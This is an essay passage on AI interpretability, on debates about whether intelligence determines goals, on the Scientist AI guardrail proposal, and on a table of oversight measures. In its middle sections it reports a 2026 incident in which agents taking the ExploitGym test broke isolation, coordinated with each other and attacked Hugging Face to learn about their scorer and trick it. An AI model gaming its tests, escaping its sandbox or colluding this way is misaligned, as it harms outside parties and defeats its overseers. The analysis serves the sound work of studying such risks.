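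Researchers found this kind of problem when they used tests that went beyond correlation. Later in 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues examined the neuron descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident. They found high error rates and little evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied.

Researchers have since turned from single neurons to the directions that sparse autoencoders find, which usually have clearer descriptions. But in 2025 researchers found that directions from networks with random weights got automatic interpretability scores about as good as those from trained networks. A random network can respond reliably to particular words because the words are already different when they enter it. A high score therefore doesn't show that a description captures anything the network has learned.

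A newer approach trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. A supervisor could then ask whether the other model is pursuing a goal that it hasn't mentioned. This is much easier than reading thousands of short descriptions, but again, a fluent answer can be wrong. The explaining model learned from cases in which its trainers knew the truth, and it may guess on unfamiliar ones. As with models that report on themselves, a good check is to insert into the activations a concept that appears nowhere in the text and see whether the explaining model reports it.

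### Tests that don't depend on persuasion

Correlation scores and human approval don't measure how the network produces its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 gives the right total, but its steps don't match the network's activations.

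They argue that networks which generalise contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They take this view partly from Deutsch and call networks "proto-explainers", though Deutsch denies that present-day programs can create explanations. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an explanation of how a network works doesn't have to explain the world, and the network doesn't have to be able to give it.

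An explanation also has to do more than match every step of a network's computation. A copy of the network's weights matches all its activations perfectly, but wouldn't help anyone understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, but add that a zip file doesn't usually help anyone understand its contents. A good explanation has to be short in a way that people can use. They admit that the whole field depends on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. If it is false for some network, any explanation simple enough to satisfy a supervisor will leave out something that matters.

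In a companion paper, the same two researchers propose judging explanations of networks by explanatory virtues, qualities that philosophers of science have long looked for in theories, such as accuracy, simplicity, unification and being hard to vary. A reviewer can then check for these virtues as well as asking whether she feels convinced. But the list can't settle how to weigh a simple explanation that misses some cases against a complicated one that covers them all, so she could still choose the weights that favour the explanation she already likes.

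Mathematical proof can sometimes settle that trade-off. Take a network that picks the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. It has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running it on all of them proves how accurate it is and requires no understanding of how it works. A much shorter proof has to use some fact about how the network works, and if the fact is wrong, the proof fails. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues wrote such proofs for small networks of this kind. They found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and that more faithful accounts of it led to stronger guarantees. They also found that small irregularities in a network, each harmless alone, add up in the proof and weaken its guarantee, which is a serious obstacle for larger models.

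The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, tries to avoid this obstacle by giving up certainty. It studies heuristic arguments, which estimate a network's behaviour from its structure. The initial estimate is based on the assumption that quantities are unrelated, and is revised when somebody points out a connection.

Suppose a network does something dangerous only when units A and B are both active, and each is active on 1 input in 1,000. With nothing else to go on, a heuristic argument multiplies the two and estimates the danger at 1 in a million. Someone then finds from the weights that both units depend on a third unit, C. C is active on 1 input in 100, and when it is active A and B each have a 1 in 10 chance of being active. The corrected estimate is

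1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,

which is a hundred times higher. A tester who ran the network on 10,000 random inputs would see no danger 99 per cent of the time if the first estimate were right, and still 37 per cent of the time if the second were. So a clean test result doesn't separate the two estimates well, but the discovery about C does. The discovery counts as an explanation because of how it changes the estimate, and not because anyone was persuaded by it. Unlike a proof, the estimate remains open to revision, since another connection might change it again.

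The Center hopes to use such explanations to catch a model that gets the expected result in the wrong way. For example, an AI system that guards a building might predict that a camera will show a smiling person. It could make the same prediction because a person will be standing there or because someone will tamper with the camera to show a picture of one. If the Center had an explanation of why the model normally makes this prediction, software could check whether the same explanation covers a new case, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

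Nobody would need to read the explanation, which might be as large as the network. The plan assumes that a computer can find these explanations with a reasonable amount of computation, rather than that people can understand everything a network does. When the Center set out the plan, it had neither a strong argument that a computer could do this nor a convincing counterexample.

The experimental evidence is still modest. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, two of the Center's researchers, tried to estimate how often small language models would produce particular words that were too rare to find by random testing. One of their methods, similar in spirit to a heuristic argument, fitted a simple statistical description to the models' internal activations. It did better than random testing but worse than methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare word and ran the model on them.

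## What explanatory ability would mean for the control of AI

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations, and its developers have told it never to cancel one without a doctor's approval. An agent that understands why the rule exists may handle a case nobody foresaw, such as a fire in the operating theatre. It may also understand how the developers check that it obeys, and therefore how to break the rule unnoticed. Which ability matters more depends on the agent's goals and whether it can change them. It may also be possible to build a system that explains things without having any goals.

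### Deutsch's case for persuasion

Deutsch thinks that forcing a thinking machine to pursue a goal would be both wrong and self-defeating. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that creates explanations can criticise any of its ideas, and its goals are ideas like any others.
2. To hold it to a fixed goal, its makers would have to stop it from considering most alternatives. This would also damage its ability to solve problems that nobody foresaw.
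3. Such an agent is a person, so treating it this way is slavery, and it would be entitled to rebel.
4. Its makers should therefore bring it up as they would a child, argue with it when they disagree, and give it the same rights as a human.

None of this applies to a program that can't create explanations. Deutsch says that giving Siri humiliating tasks might be weird but would not harm Siri.

Deutsch accepts that thinking machines could be dangerous in the way that humans are, and that some would be criminals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that society couldn't credibly punish a being that can restore itself from a backup. Deutsch replies that the original would have to share its hardware with any running copy, and that a court could reduce a criminal machine's access to hardware by fining it.

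His evidence for step 2 is partly historical. He says that for hundreds of thousands of years, people with minds as capable as ours invented almost nothing, because their societies trained children to dread anything new. This training also made them bad at dealing with unexpected problems. He expects a machine whose makers force it into a single obsession to have the same weakness, and this is his answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of an AI that turns the planet into paperclips.

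This is weak evidence, because nobody knows what prehistoric people thought. It also makes step 1 less reassuring, because if our ancestors could criticise any idea but hardly ever criticised their tribe's aims, an agent can go a very long time without using its ability to revise its goals.

Step 2 also treats limits on thought and limits on action as the same. The law forbids murder but lets novelists plan one on paper. Deutsch's own proposal to fine criminal machines is a limit on action. A developer could likewise let an agent think about anything while restricting which computers it can reach. If the agent is a person, this may be unjust imprisonment, but Deutsch hasn't shown that it would ruin the agent's creativity. In his 2012 essay, as quoted by Gizmodo, he warns that "creative beings cannot be enslaved forever". That may be true, but a developer might need control for only a few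 years, while people learn whether they can trust the agent.

Persuasion protects people only if the better argument tends to win. AI systems can already out-persuade elite debaters, so a human who disputes such a system's goals might give way even if they were right.

The proposal to grant rights depends on knowing which machines are people. According to Deutsch, no finite test can establish this, and nobody understands creativity well enough to identify it by inspecting a program. A developer who mistakes a tool for a person gives up the right to switch it off when it is faulty, while one who mistakes a person for a tool does that person a serious injustice and, if Deutsch is right, gives it a reason to rebel. Deutsch's expectation that we will know a thinking machine when we see one is weak guidance when either mistake could do such harm.

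A company can start another thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon, but nobody can yet speed up a human brain. His point that faster hardware will speed up human thought too may still be true in the long run.

### Whether intelligence determines goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he named in 2012, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. The thesis implies that an agent's ability to find explanations doesn't determine what it wants. Richard Kuhn, for example, won a Nobel Prize for his work on the chemistry of vitamins, and in 1944 he discovered the nerve agent soman while working for the German army.

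Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They object that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. In step 1 it means general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. In step 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. Both premises are plausible when read this way, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

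Müller and Cannon also doubt that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout would save the argument. If both premises are about general intelligence, step 2 becomes doubtful, because humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and a greater intellect should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, step 1 becomes doubtful. A chess program has no information about anything beyond the board, so it can't decide to seize the electricity supply. To become dangerous, it would have to consider what outside the game affects its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can do that couldn't also consider whether winning is worth it. They find it arbitrary to imagine an improved Go program that can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but can't think that keeping a promise is better than breaking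 it.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could have both thoughts. It might consider the claim about promises and reject it, just as a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim is false, since keeping a promise doesn't lead to more wins when everything else is equal. If "better" means something else, such as "causes less suffering", the program could agree with the claim and not care.

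He also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs some standard by which to compare the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. But a more powerful AI might, for example, threaten to destroy it and its paperclips unless it adopts the new goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maximiser would then rewrite its own goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

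This is a good reply if the agent has one stable final goal and judges everything by it. Häggström admits some circularity here, since the existence of such goals is part of the theory he is defending. He also doubts that humans have final goals. Language models may resemble us in this respect, because they learn from text by millions of people with conflicting aims and then from several kinds of reward. Such an agent's goals could well change when it thinks about them, as Müller and Cannon expect.

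But an agent that can revise its goals will not necessarily revise them towards good ones. For reflection to make it safe, the agent has to question its goals, be moved to change them, and arrive at new ones that are good for people. What we know of humans supports only the possibility of questioning and change. Häggström thinks that to guarantee a good result, three disputed philosophical claims would all have to be true:

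- there are objective moral truths (moral realism);
- any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them (a form of moral cognitivism);
- any such agent that knows them will act on them (a form of moral internalism).

If moral realism is 50 per cent likely, and each of the other two claims is 50 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 12.5 per cent. Even if all three are true, people might not be safe. Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality demands as much pleasure as possible. An AI that acted on it might replace human beings with matter arranged to produce pleasure more efficiently.

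A defender of Deutsch can make the more modest claim that goals often depend on beliefs, which better explanations can correct. For much of the twentieth century, many doctors gave newborn babies little or no pain relief during surgery, partly because they believed that newborns hardly felt pain. They changed their practice after researchers showed otherwise. But the new knowledge improved their conduct because they already cared whether babies were in pain, whereas it would only have made a cruel person more effective at causing it.

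The orthogonality thesis is also easy to overstate. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the modest claim that an intelligent AI could have bad goals and then arguing as if this were likely. The criticism is fair, because the thesis shows only that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals. The likelihood of bad goals depends on how developers train their systems.

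*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects even the modest version, and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that evolved intelligence is inseparable from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Something similar is probably true of neural networks, which learn whatever improves their scores in training. But if a network's values come from the same training as its intelligence, they will be the values that training rewarded, which may include passing a test by any means available.

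Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. So a system that can't create explanations can still be a serious danger, even if Deutsch is right that it raises no question of slavery.

### Agents that investigated their own test

An agent that is good at explaining things can apply this ability to its own situation. This leads to a more specific worry:

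1. An agent that understands how its supervisors check its work can predict which actions they will notice, reward or punish.
2. If the agent wants something its supervisors don't, it can use these predictions to pass the checks without doing what the checks were meant to ensure.
3. Agents that are better at explaining things will usually understand their own situation better.
4. So the better an agent is at explaining, the less its supervisors can conclude from the fact that it passed.

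In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were supposed to be taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into software through a particular weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the designers had not intended. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

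Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, another non-profit. The agents already had the answers, because within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, and fail them if they had used the wrong method. In his own summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn about the scorer so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared equipment and passwords.

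The agents' explanation of the scoring was wrong. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not included the check the agents feared, so the agents could have submitted their flags. The mistake was reasonable because, as one commenter points out in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the published version of ExploitGym does penalise answers obtained in an unintended way. The agents even ran experiments on the scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to give the others information.

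The incident is clear evidence for part of the argument, which supervisors can no longer treat as purely theoretical. Agents that could not honestly pass a test tried to work out how their evaluators would judge them, planned around what they concluded, and harmed an outside company in the process.

This case doesn't show that better explainers are harder to oversee in general, because nobody compared these agents with less capable ones in the same situation. Agents with a better explanation of how the scoring worked might have done less damage, since they could have submitted their flags and stopped, and might have left Hugging Face alone. But OpenAI would then have had excellent scores and less reason to suspect anything, which is a different reason to worry that better explainers are harder to oversee.

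The incident also has other possible causes. The impossible tasks left some agents with no honest way to pass. According to one LessWrong commenter, the investigators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be broken in the intended way. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) discusses reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the intended task, and says that persistence can amplify misaligned behaviour. OpenAI, quoted in Reece (2026), says that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer. All of this fits the finding about motive. The agents tried to understand the scorer in order to pass, and they kept trying to pass when they should have stopped.

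The evidence for the motive comes largely from the agents' chains of thought, which don't always reflect their actual reasoning. It also covers only 7 to 13 July, though agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages during training since May. The investigators couldn't run the internal OpenAI model responsible for most of the activity, so they couldn't test whether changing its circumstances would change its behaviour.

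The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity. Wijk described the AI analysis as "very credulous" and said that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might have missed it. If supervisors can't read the evidence themselves, they need a machine that can explain what other machines have done and is harder to fool than GPT-5.6 Sol.

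METR has called for companies to investigate serious incidents more thoroughly, including what "motives" were behind them and how training produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An experiment would be better. Developers could give some agents a true account of how a test is scored, some a false account and some none, vary whether the tasks are possible, and measure how often the agents cheat and how often supervisors catch them. This would show whether the cheating depends on the agents' understanding of the scoring or whether impossible tasks are enough to cause it.

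Understanding the situation also made at least one agent behave better. It worked out that another agent was probably attacking Hugging Face, reasoned that this was malicious, and did not take part. An agent that had designed part of the attack vetoed a plan to deceive people. Understanding a situation can help an agent do harm or refuse to, much as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

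The incident is also awkward for Deutsch. If the agents were not thinkers in his sense, then programs without creativity can overcome a long series of unforeseen obstacles and cause serious harm in the process. If they were, training them on rewards did not destroy their creativity. He could reply that they were too obsessed with the test to see that they should give up, an impairment of the kind he predicts. He may be right, but Bostrom worries about just such an agent, one that is inventive about everything except its goal.

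### Explaining without acting

If the danger comes from what agents want and do, developers could try to build a system that only explains. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose one that they call Scientist AI. Their argument is roughly this:

1. An AI system becomes dangerous by combining intelligence with goals and the means to pursue them.
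2. A system can explain what it observes, and estimate how likely things are, without pursuing goals in the world.
3. Such a system could provide many of the benefits that people want from advanced AI.
4. So developers should build explainers before they build superintelligent agents, or instead of them.

The proposed system has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. It doesn't pick the best theory and ignore the others. If T stands for a theory, the probability of an answer is

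P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(T | data) × P(answer | question, T),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Each theory counts in proportion to how likely it is given the data.

Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the system as a research tool, including for research on how to build more powerful AI safely. They also want it to serve as a guardrail, which checks what an ordinary AI agent proposes to do and blocks anything too risky. Suppose an agent wants to delete some old files to free up space on a hospital's computers. One theory, with a probability of 0.9, is that the files are spare copies, in which case the chance of serious harm is 0.001. Another, with a probability of 0.1, is that they are the only records of some patients, in which case it is 0.5. The total risk is

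0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509,

or about 5 per cent. A guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would block the deletion. One that relied only on the likelier theory would put the risk at 0.1 per cent and allow it.

The proposal includes several precautions against hidden goals. The system would summarize its reasons, and a person or another AI could ask it to justify any step in more depth. It could also make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. Otherwise, the system could make its forecasts come true by publishing them. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win an election might help that candidate win.

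Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to become safer as developers give it more computing power, because the correct probabilities are the single best solution to its training. But the system is guaranteed to reach that solution only in the limit of unlimited computing power. Any real system would be a neural network that approximates those probabilities, and its errors might be largest in the unusual cases where a guardrail matters most. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it can't show how large the errors would be.

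One objection to step 2 is that explaining the world requires experiments, and someone has to choose them. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system which only predicts can help to design experiments. One standard method is to look for experiments about which the theories make different predictions. If theories A and B are equally likely, one experiment might have a 0.9 probability of a positive result if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. A positive result would raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9, and a negative one would lower it to 0.1. In another experiment, a positive result might have a probability of 0.5 under both theories, so the result would not change their probabilities. The system can calculate this without wanting to know the answer, and leave a person to decide whether to run the experiment.

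This works as long as a person makes the decision. If a laboratory lets the system choose experiments, has robots carry them out and feeds back the results, the whole arrangement is choosing actions to achieve a goal, even if only to reduce uncertainty. Pursuing that goal can cause harm, because the most informative experiment may be dangerous or illegal. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was partly an attempt to gather information.

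Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what happened after each action. They rely on security, law and the guardrail itself to prevent this. Whether explanation stays separate from agency therefore depends on how people use the system as well as on its design. Companies would have an incentive to make it an agent, because automating the person's role would save time and money.

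Deutsch objects that Bayesian updating can't produce new guesses. This doesn't refute Scientist AI, which is meant to generate its own theories, but it means that a great deal depends on how well it generates them. If neither a person nor the system had thought of the theory that the hospital's files are the only copies, the calculated risk would have been 0.1 per cent and the guardrail would have let the agent delete the files. Asking the same system to check its own experiments has this weakness too, because if it lacks a theory when it chooses an experiment, it will also lack that theory when it judges whether the experiment is safe.

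On Deutsch's view, the proposal may not work, because a system that can't create new explanations won't make deep discoveries, and one that can is a person with its own goals, whom its makers have enslaved. But this depends on his claim that the ability to explain comes all at once, together with the ability to choose one's own problems, and he admits that part of this is a guess. José Penadés and his colleagues chose the question about DNA that spreads between bacteria, yet Google's AI co-scientist proposed the right mechanism, with the help of one of their earlier papers. This suggests that a system can help to explain something without choosing what to explain. It doesn't show that the system has no goals, since the co-scientist is a group of agents.

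Even partial success would be useful, because a guardrail only has to identify ways an ordinary action might go wrong and give honest probabilities for them. That task is easier and more testable than explaining quantum gravity.

### Which safety measures would still work

Different safety measures rely on different facts about a system. Limits on which computers it can use work whether or not it can explain its reasons, if it can't get around those limits. Reading the reasons it gives helps only if they accurately reflect why it acted. A fixed test works best on a system that can't figure out how the test is scored.

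An agent that can explain itself faithfully may still choose not to. So even when the table lists a system as having this ability, supervisors need some evidence that its current explanation is faithful, such as a match between the reasons it gives and the activity inside its network. The table's entries about persuasion and rights assume that Deutsch is right about which agents are people.

| Can it create explanations? | Can it explain itself faithfully? | Measures that gain force | Measures that lose force |
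|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Tests on cases like those it will meet in use; limits on what it can access; studies of the inside of the network, to find shortcuts that the tests miss | Asking for its reasons; approval by people who have only its explanation to go on; persuasion |
| No | Yes | Reading its reasons to find mistaken rules and correct them; choosing new tests in the light of what it reports | Relying on its judgement in unfamiliar situations, since it may have no account of what would be different there; persuasion |
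| Yes | No | Limits on access that don't depend on its cooperation; studies of the inside of the network; surprise checks; independent checkers, such as software that verifies proofs | Fixed tests whose scoring it can work out; monitoring its chain of thought; judging its plans by how convincing they sound; persuasion, since nobody can tell whether it has really changed its mind |
| Yes | Yes | Reading its plans before it acts; asking it to find weaknesses in its own supervision; arguing with it about its goals, and granting it rights if it is a person | Fixed tests whose scoring it can work out; forcing a permanent goal on it; any check that works only while it doesn't know about the check |
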